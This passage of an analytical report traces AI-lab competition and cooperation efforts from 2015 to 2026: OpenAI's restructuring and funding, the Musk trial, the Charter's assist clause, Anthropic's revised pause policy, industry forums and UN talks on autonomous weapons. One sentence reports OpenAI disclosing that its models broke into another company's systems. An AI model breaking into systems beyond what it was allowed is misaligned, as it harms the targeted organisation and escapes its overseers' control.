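In March 2019 the founders created a subsidiary that could sell shares in its profits. To protect the original purpose, they gave the non-profit's board control of the subsidiary and capped investors' earnings, with anything beyond the cap going to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost money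 as a result. Altman later recalled someone saying that a non-profit would get too little done, while with a for-profit "too much will happen."

Microsoft became the main investor. In 2016 it had offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI promote its products. Musk replied that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the condition. It began investing in 2019, and by late 2025 it had put in more than $13 billion (according to the business site Verdict), about a hundred times what all the donors had given.

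Investors on that scale wanted a simpler company. OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter from April 2025, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. As its signatories understood the plan, the non-profit would lose control, the profit cap would probably go, and public officials would lose the power to enforce a duty to put humanity first. The letter addressed a proposal, so it does not describe the final terms. OpenAI completed the conversion that October, as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports.

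The non-profit still exists as a foundation attached to the company. Brockman testified in 2026 that the foundation held more than $150 billion in equity, and he called it "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*. The foundation could do a great deal of good with that money, but it can hardly be neutral about which competitor wins when most of its wealth is shares in one of them.

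In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, *OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI*, 2026). That was more than 900 times as much as all the donations to the non-profit. Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion of the total, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

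In November OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, also cites a report that the company had committed to more than $665 billion of chips and data centres. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

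This greatly increased OpenAI's exposure, which is Askell and colleagues' term for what a developer stands to lose by cooperating alone. It was small when OpenAI was a charity with a few dozen staff. In 2025 OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). A company in that position depends on investors who expect it to grow. If it slowed down alone, it would still owe money for chips and might struggle to raise more.

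### How departures added labs

When Musk left OpenAI in 2018, he said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one at Tesla. In 2023 he founded xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025.

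In May 2015 Altman argued that AI was coming anyway, so it had better come first from someone more responsible than the current leader. Any new founder can make the same argument just as well, including against OpenAI, so it doesn't limit the number of labs. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that the judge at the 2026 trial pointed out that Musk, despite his warnings, was "creating a company that is in the exact same space".

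At least one of the new labs is a major one. According to Deutscher, Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it lists its shares, though some of its investors reportedly thought that unrealistic. OpenAI's founders set out to make the race safer but ended up helping to add competitors, which usually raises the risk in the 2013 model.

The one chance to reduce the number of competitors came in 2023, when OpenAI met Anthropic to discuss a merger in the few days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. The trial confirmed the meeting, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. Merging teams is one of the remedies that Armstrong and colleagues recommended, but these talks took place during a management crisis and did not lead to a merger.

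The founders feared that a single company would own AGI, but by December 2026 several labs were competing at the frontier. In answers he drafted for *Wired* in March 2016, Brockman had argued that if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check." He may yet be right, but in most models of AI races, evenly matched labs also make the race dangerous. The founders' progress toward putting AGI in many hands therefore made it harder to achieve the calmer race they also wanted.

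### Openness as a forecast of its own

Many people took the "open" in OpenAI to mean that it would give away its research. Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is blacked out wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might well increase the danger. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues.

In his reply of 2 January 2016, Sutskever conceded that if AI improves itself very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a lab that publishes everything makes things easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. As AI came nearer, he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and said "it's totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering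 "Yup."

This was an excellent forecast but a weaker basis for public trust, because the founders praised openness in interviews while privately expecting to cut back on it. They didn't hide the idea completely, as Brockman told *Wired*'s fact-checker that giving away research might not be the best approach in the longer term.

Nick Bostrom, one of the three researchers behind the 2013 model, addressed the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about safety techniques and a lab's goals was probably good all round. He thought openness about source code and science was probably good in the short run too, but could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. If followers can copy the leader's methods, its lead shrinks, and it can no longer take time for precautions without risking being overtaken.

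The arithmetic of the race model shows how much this could matter. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.4. If it publishes its methods and the lead falls to 0.1, it can choose only 0.2. (The later finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that public information usually lowers the risk doesn't contradict this. They were looking at whether rivals know how strong a team is, and Bostrom was looking at whether they can copy what makes it strong.)

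In April 2018, when OpenAI was publishing most of its research, its Charter said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This came true. The technical report for GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, the hardware, the training data and the training method. The report cited "the competitive landscape" first and safety second, so the Charter had predicted the change but named only one of the two reasons. This was an easier forecast than most of those about cooperation, since OpenAI was predicting its own behaviour.

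The first big test came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI held back the full version because people might misuse it, for instance to produce fake news in bulk. It released increasingly large versions over the following months and the full one in November. In April 2026, Altman called the concern "a misplaced worry" in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), though one that led OpenAI to "iterative deployment". By that he means releasing each generation of AI as it comes, so that society can get used to it and the lab can learn from the results.

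He is probably right that GPT-2 was harmless. Restraint was also easy, because OpenAI had no product to sell and lost little by waiting nine months. The lesson it drew, to deploy iteratively, also suits a company with customers. Iterative deployment has advantages for safety, since people find problems in use that nobody finds in a lab. But each release also shows competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to respond.

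OpenAI lets people use its AI but keeps most of the science internal, so access is what remains of its original openness. In the same essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI aims to get "truly general AI" to as many people as it can. This is close to what Sutskever told Musk in 2016.

### What the trial settled

The case went to trial in Oakland at the end of April 2026. Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the 2025 conversion. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he told the jury, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

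OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt replied that there was no record of anyone promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit forever or open-source everything. Savitt said Musk really cared about beating Google, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The emails partly support both sides. Musk accepted less openness in 2016, and in 2017 he wanted a for-profit company, provided that he controlled it. But after the talks collapsed, Altman told Musk that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and four months later Brockman wrote that they must try their best to keep it. This was a weaker commitment than a promise, but a donor could reasonably have found it somewhat reassuring.

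The jury did not have to weigh any of this, because on 18 May, after two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about lateness, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal.

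So the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its founding promises, or how far a non-profit may restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. The law professor Shubha Ghosh said in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Weighs in on a Possible Appeal by Elon Musk* that "it's not quite clear whether we ever will get to see" a ruling on the substance.

The court also did not consider whether OpenAI had made AI more dangerous. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's side paid to testify as an expert, said the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. But SecurityWeek notes that the judge had told the lawyers beforehand that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

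### Would a poorer OpenAI have mattered?

OpenAI's leaders reply that without capital, the non-profit would have had no influence. In a 2022 text message that OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had seen "no alternative to a structure change" because it needed so much capital. The Charter had already said that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

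The reply is very strong on money. The $130.5 million donors gave would pay for slightly less than one day of OpenAI's computing at the 2026 rate. A more determined charity could perhaps have raised ten times as much, but that would have paid for only about another week. Musk agreed at the time that OpenAI needed billions a year, and nobody has found a way to raise that from donations.

The reply is weaker when we consider what the influence was for. OpenAI needed the money, and used it well, if the aim was to build AGI before Google or at least to stop Google from having it alone. But if the aim was to calm the race, OpenAI needed other labs to trust it, and the money made that harder. Brockman noted in January 2018 that governments mistrusted advice from companies and that OpenAI could offer them something "trusted" and "unbiased". A small OpenAI could have kept that reputation more easily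 than one with $665 billion of commitments.

Without OpenAI, Google might have raced just as hard against Facebook or a Chinese company, so OpenAI's growth may have made little difference to the pace. We can't test this, but the hope that a neutral lab would turn the contest into a shared effort did not come true, for a reason that someone could have spotted early. In 2015 the founders thought a lot about who would sit on the board, but much less about what the lab would need if it succeeded, who could supply it, and what those people would want in return.

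## Company promises and joint industry bodies

OpenAI's growth left little of the neutral lab its founders had planned. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI had also promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that labs nearing AGI would be too busy racing each other to take proper precautions. It would settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", but it gave one example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

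This stop-competing clause went further than anything the Asilomar signers endorsed. But it can make the leading developer more careful only if that developer believes the promise during the race. The developer therefore needs to know whether it qualifies, who will decide, and what it will get.

### The terms of the clause

OpenAI didn't define "value-aligned", but the term most naturally means a project that shares OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. In 2018, DeepMind was the project most likely to build AGI first. Less than seven months before the Charter came out, Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that they feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. So the clause may never have covered the rival most likely to trigger it, in which case the promise committed OpenAI to little.

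The Charter also doesn't say who decides whether a rival project qualifies. That leaves the decision to OpenAI, which has the most to lose if one does. OpenAI would also have poor evidence, because labs keep their best unreleased models to themselves, and a rival that wanted OpenAI to stop competing would have reason to exaggerate its progress.

The example trigger is less precise than it looks because it depends on what "success" means. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the remaining obstacles to AGI fall within two years, and that three closely matched labs would then each have a 90% chance of finishing in time. Each lab has a 54% chance of building AGI by the deadline, so all three meet the condition. But if success means building it first, each has a chance of only about 20%, and none meets the condition. The example suits a race with one clear leader, but the race that developed didn't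 have one.

"Assist" could mean lending staff and computing power, handing over research, or just helping with safety tests. In February 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them", which sounds narrower than assisting the project itself. "Stop competing" is also unclear. OpenAI might stop training larger models but keep selling its existing ones, or it might leave the market. If it left by agreement with its main competitor, it would also have to justify the deal to competition authorities, which try to prevent agreements like that.

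### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, and talked to Anthropic by the end of that weekend. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) reported, citing two people briefed on the matter, that the board asked Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies, and that he declined both. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*, the aim was to get Amodei as chief executive.

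Sutskever, who sat on the board, later gave a different version under oath. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he doesn't know which side made contact, but that Anthropic proposed to merge with OpenAI "and take over its leadership". He says Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea on a call with the board but raised practical obstacles, which he couldn't identify. The talks lasted "extremely briefly". He was "very unhappy" about the proposal, and he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Helen Toner most of all.

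Toner disputes this. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* reports that after the deposition came out, she wrote that she hadn't made the call happen and that she disagreed with his memory that the others supported a merger. But she testified in the Musk case that appointing Amodei was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*.

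OpenAI's board was prepared to hand its lab to a safety-minded rival, which resembles what the clause promised, but no one in these accounts argues that Anthropic was about to build AGI. OpenAI had the strongest public model at the time, GPT-4, and its directors urgently needed a chief executive. Sutskever didn't mention the Charter in his testimony about the talks. Asked why he opposed a merger, he answered, "I just didn't want to." The promise should be marked "not yet due" as of November 2023 because its trigger had not occurred.

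The weekend is better evidence about whether OpenAI could have carried out the promise. Nearly all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board backed down, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. A board that promises to assist a rival depends on employees who can leave and on computers that largely belong to someone else. Personal history mattered too, even among people who agreed about the dangers of AGI and had worked in the same building. In the deposition, a lawyer read from Sutskever's notes that Amodei, while still at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that his overall sense was that Amodei's conditions had been unfair.

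### The argument of March 2026

By March 2026, critics were arguing that the trigger had been met. In October 2025 Altman had set OpenAI the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, while admitting that it might fail. The critics reasoned that if OpenAI thought it could do this within about two years, labs with similarly strong models presumably could too. They concluded that OpenAI should stop and help Anthropic or Google, since both had such models and said they took safety seriously.

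Setting a goal doesn't show how likely it is to be met, and an automated researcher doesn't quite meet the Charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Those objections get weaker every year. A more serious problem is that OpenAI promised to assist a project that came close to AGI *before* it did, and in 2026 several labs were close together. If OpenAI had joined Anthropic, both would still have been racing Google. OpenAI wrote the clause for a race between one leader and one follower, and it gives no guidance for a race among several labs.

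The critics still have a point. OpenAI can hardly tell investors that AGI is near, see other labs keep pace with it, and treat the promise's trigger as remote. People who agree on how good every lab's models are could still disagree about whether the trigger had been met, so this report marks the promise "too vague to score". OpenAI could have avoided this by naming an outside judge in 2018, when it would have given up very little by doing so.

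### Does the clause still stand?

On paper, the clause gained legal weight. In 2018 it was only a public statement. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* notes that the operating agreement of the for-profit subsidiary then put the Charter's principles ahead of profit. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and accepted separate conditions from Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that requires the new for-profit company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the original plan, counted the clause among the commitments that survived.

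Delaware's attorney general represents the non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and could object if the company dropped the Charter. Most voluntary commitments have much less legal backing. But the condition concerns the Charter's principles in general, and so many of its terms are open to interpretation that a violation would be hard to show.

Much would depend on whether OpenAI classified stepping aside for a rival as a safety decision or a business one. Under the Delaware conditions, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' money, on "safety and security issues". On a business decision, they could also weigh investors' losses, which would be enormous. The promise to step aside appears under "Long-term safety" in the Charter, which supports treating it as a safety issue. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) points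 out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers.

The non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, but the two boards have almost the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, became the second of the non-profit's eleven directors without a seat on the company's board. The first was Zico Kolter, who chairs the non-profit's safety committee. He testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The committee can therefore slow a release, and has done so, but helping a competitor release its model would be a much larger step.

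In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles without the clause. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Under this version, all the labs pause temporarily and then continue, and none gives way to another. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

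That was overstated, because the Charter page still included the clause in August. The new principles exist alongside the Charter, and Altman didn't announce that they replaced it. But he did promise in them to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", so it is odd that they omit the company's most famous commitment without explanation. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission, due that autumn, to confirm that the commitment still held and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

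OpenAI may have left the clause unused because Altman's views had changed, rather than out of bad faith. The clause would put the most powerful technology in the world in the hands of a single trusted project, and by 2026 Altman was arguing against concentrating AGI in that way. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" about it and that the answer was "for no one to have the ring", Euronews reported. Someone who believes that shouldn't want to help any one lab win, however careful it is. On 30 November 2026 he and Brockman proposed common safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. That, too, would require every lab to hold back together. At the end of 2026, OpenAI had neither withdrawn the clause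 nor shown any sign of planning to use it.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018, two months after the Charter, Google made a promise that did not depend on a disputable condition. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded with a set of AI principles. They included a list of things Google would not build, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

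For a while Google gave up business to keep this promise, and the Pentagon used other suppliers instead. Google let the Maven contract lapse, and in October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles.

In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together, including on national security. The pledge concerned customers, not rival labs, so dropping it wasn't a failure of cooperation. It is still a useful example for forecasters of an unenforced promise, which in this case lasted about six years and eight months. Google had made it to calm its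 own staff, and by 2025 staff protest was a smaller threat than falling behind in AI.

### The Seoul commitments and what followed

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The first group included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. They agreed to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

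The first part of the promise had a deadline, and anyone could check whether companies had met it. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. No lab had published such a policy before 2023, so this is a respectable result for a promise without penalties.

The second part is much harder to check, since each company sets its own thresholds and decides when it has crossed them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe to release, faced a serious test in 2026. Not For Private Gain gives a critic's account of it, but often cites OpenAI's own statements. Under the framework, OpenAI would stop developing a model once it reached "critical" capabilities in certain fields, and would write the safeguards for such models before any model reached that level. In August, weeks after disclosing that its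 models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI made a preliminary finding that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, but the framework did not yet include the safeguards.

OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, announced new protections and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The promise had some effect, since the company did slow down. But OpenAI was setting the conditions for resuming while it badly wanted to resume, and it is hard to set a strict standard in that position.

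California had meanwhile passed SB 53, a law that penalizes large developers that don't follow the safety frameworks they publish. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with that law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain compared it with the older framework and found the new one weaker. The new framework has no rule about stopping development at critical capability. On tests by outsiders, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework remains in force as a voluntary policy. OpenAI therefore promised less in the document where breaking a promise can bring penalties, as any company's lawyers would have advised.

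### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made the firmest promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, but it had written down in advance what it would test for. Other labs, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, soon published similar policies, and the Seoul commitments spread the idea further.

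In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors went ahead at full speed. Under the new policy, Anthropic will publish regular reports on the risks of its models and match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

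The 2013 race model supports Kaplan's argument. If one of several close followers drops out, another is still right behind, so the leader can't relax much. A leader can slow down a little and stay ahead, and the new policy provides for a delay only when Anthropic leads. But the labs take turns in front, so Anthropic will seldom be sure that it leads, and it alone decides whether it does.

Critics answered that everyone already knew about competitors in 2023. They argued that the promise was valuable only if it held when rivals were moving fast, because a company that loses nothing by pausing doesn't need a pledge to do it. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, found the change understandable but worried that without firm thresholds the danger might rise gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

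The pause commitment was never quite as firm as its reputation. Earlier versions let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, and OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in 2025. These clauses were fairly accurate conditional forecasts of the companies' own behavior, and anyone who read them could have predicted how the commitment would end.

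| Promise | Trigger | Judge | Cost of breaking it | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing with a safe rival and assist it | Rival close to AGI; example of a better-than-even chance within two years | OpenAI | Reputation; since 2025, possible action by two attorneys general | Not withdrawn, never used |
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | None, always in force | Google | Anger among staff, reputation | Withdrawn in February 2025 |
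| Seoul signers, 2024: no model above intolerable risk | Each company's own thresholds | Each company | Reputation; in California, penalties for breaking a published framework | Many published policies; the rest is hard to check |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safety falls behind | Capability tests written in advance | Anthropic | Reputation, trust of staff | Replaced by a narrower promise in February 2026 |

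In all four cases, the company that made the promise also judges whether it applies. This matters more than how the triggers are worded, since Anthropic's trigger was fairly exact and its promise still failed.

### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI. It was supposed to study good practice, explain AI to the public and give companies, academics and charities a place to talk. Its founding tenets included building a culture of cooperation and trust among AI researchers. The founders said it would not lobby governments, and they gave it no power over its members.

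Apple joined the Partnership on AI in January 2017. The board added several outsiders at the same time, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI. Baidu became the first Chinese member in October 2018. By then the Partnership had dozens of members, most of them non-profits, and an observer could reasonably have cited it as a sign of growing cooperation.

Brockman wrote in 2018 that the Partnership had been created to "steal OpenAI's thunder". The timing is consistent with his claim, since the Partnership was announced nine months after OpenAI's launch. But he was not a neutral witness, and five companies under growing public scrutiny had other reasons to want a respectable joint body. His remark is most interesting as evidence of OpenAI's own attitude, because it shows that one of its leaders saw the two organisations as competing for credit, even though both existed to make AI development more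 cooperative.

Baidu left the Partnership on AI in 2020, citing the cost of membership, while relations between the United States and China were worsening. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned the same year. It complained that civil society's role was shrinking and said it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes.

The Partnership did produce useful work. In a 2019 report, it advised American courts against using the risk-scoring software then available to decide who stays in jail before trial. It helped to launch the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm. In 2023 it issued guidance on releasing large models safely, and guidelines on labelling AI-generated media that OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC backed. Most of this work deals with how organisations use AI. None of it gave a lab a reason to wait for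 another lab, and the Partnership's large membership made it a poor place to discuss anything confidential.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, which has a much narrower purpose. It works on the safety of advanced models, including how to test them for dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking and how to protect them from theft. Only companies that build the most capable models can join. Amazon and Meta did so in 2024, but xAI and the Chinese labs stayed outside in the Forum's first years. With several foundations, the Forum also started a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, which is little compared with what its members spend but a lot for many academic groups.

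The Frontier Model Forum's most substantial achievement is a March 2025 agreement under which member companies share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Askell and colleagues recommended this kind of sharing in 2019, and under their model it is a relatively easy form of cooperation. A company that warns its rivals about a new way of tricking chatbots loses little, and it gains when they share warnings in return. Slowing down is harder because a company that does it alone may permanently lose customers and staff.

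Neither body has tried to arrange a slowdown, so it would be unfair to blame them for not achieving one. A 2016 forecast that the big companies would sit on the same boards, write shared guidelines and exchange technical warnings would have been right. The mistake was to expect this cooperation to lead to restraint.

Some of the best cooperation happened outside both bodies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results, including some that embarrassed the other company. In 2018, it would have been bold to forecast that two leading labs would test each other's systems. The companies arranged the tests without needing a charter or a forum, but included only models that were already on the market.

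## Treaties and international institutions

No outside body judged whether the companies kept their promises, and few of the promises carried a penalty. A treaty can provide both an outside judge and penalties, so people who doubted the labs often looked to governments. Between 2015 and 2018 they asked governments for a ban on autonomous weapons, an international AI agency, and a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

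### The demands of 2015 to 2018

The most specific demand was about weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), released on 28 July 2015, called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had the idea for the letter, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed it by the next day, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015).

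The signers set no deadline for the ban, but they forecast that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and this came true. By November 2026, activists said that drones able to strike on their own had already been used in war, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The signers also expected autonomous weapons to become cheap and ubiquitous, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". That forecast is too vague to score because it has no date and no test of ubiquity.

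A second letter, in August 2017, went to the UN body that handles such weapons. Bhandari reported that it was the idea of Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Industry urges United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons*, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries signed it. They included Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The letter implored governments to find a way to prevent an arms race. People often remember it as a demand for a ban, but Fortune (2017) noted that only the press release used that word.

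In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind and about 2,400 individuals signed it. The signatories also asked governments to pass laws, but because they had made a promise about their own conduct, the pledge could have some effect without diplomats.

The proposals for institutions were less specific. In February 2018 the legal scholar Olivia Erdélyi and the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, which would begin as a forum for discussion and standards. They set no date for creating it. In *The New York Times* in July 2017, the psychologist Gary Marcus called for a CERN-like international AI mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good. European researchers launched a network called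 CLAIRE in 2018 and asked for a central facility that would do for AI in Europe what CERN does for physics. That December, Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Some people thought these steps would build on each other. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended cooperating early on concrete issues with lower stakes, to set precedents for harder agreements later. This is good advice if the early issue has low stakes, but autonomous weapons, though concrete, already had high stakes for militaries that expected to need them.

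Others were doubtful from the start. The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that states were unlikely to make and keep an effective ban, because successful bans had tended to cover narrowly defined weapons that armies could do without. The robotics journalist Evan Ackerman responded to the 2015 letter within days, arguing that no declaration or formal ban, even a widely ratified one, would stop people from building armed autonomous robots.

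### How the weapons convention works

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States adopted the convention in 1980, and 128 have ratified it. The main treaty is mostly procedural. The rules on weapons are in five protocols, each about one type of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and a state is bound only by the protocols it accepts. The most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left after a war, dates from 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

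The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a new protocol by objecting. A state can already avoid being bound by a protocol by declining to ratify it. Blocking the protocol also prevents the other 127 from adopting a rule under the convention that they could use to embarrass that state or put pressure on its suppliers and allies.

Consensus also has an advantage. The states with the most advanced weapons keep taking part because nobody can outvote them, and a rule they did accept would cover the arsenals that matter most. But they have little reason to accept one if they expect to lead in the technology and face no penalty for refusing.

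Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group moved slowly, partly because it rarely met. Its 2023 mandate gave it ten days of meetings a year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 took 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

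Most of what changed was the wording of the group's mandate. In December 2021 its task was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). From 2023 it was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch ambassador called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so supporters and opponents of a ban could both accept the phrase. In September 2026 the group agreed on its set of elements, and the question of what to do with them went to a review conference that November.

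### The review conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028. According to a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), ninety-eight states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

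The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. Løvold (2026) describes what happened to the plan over the following days in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but he gives the successive wordings in detail. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they haven't agreed on. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and by that night it was "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

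At about two on Saturday morning, the text still gave states a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

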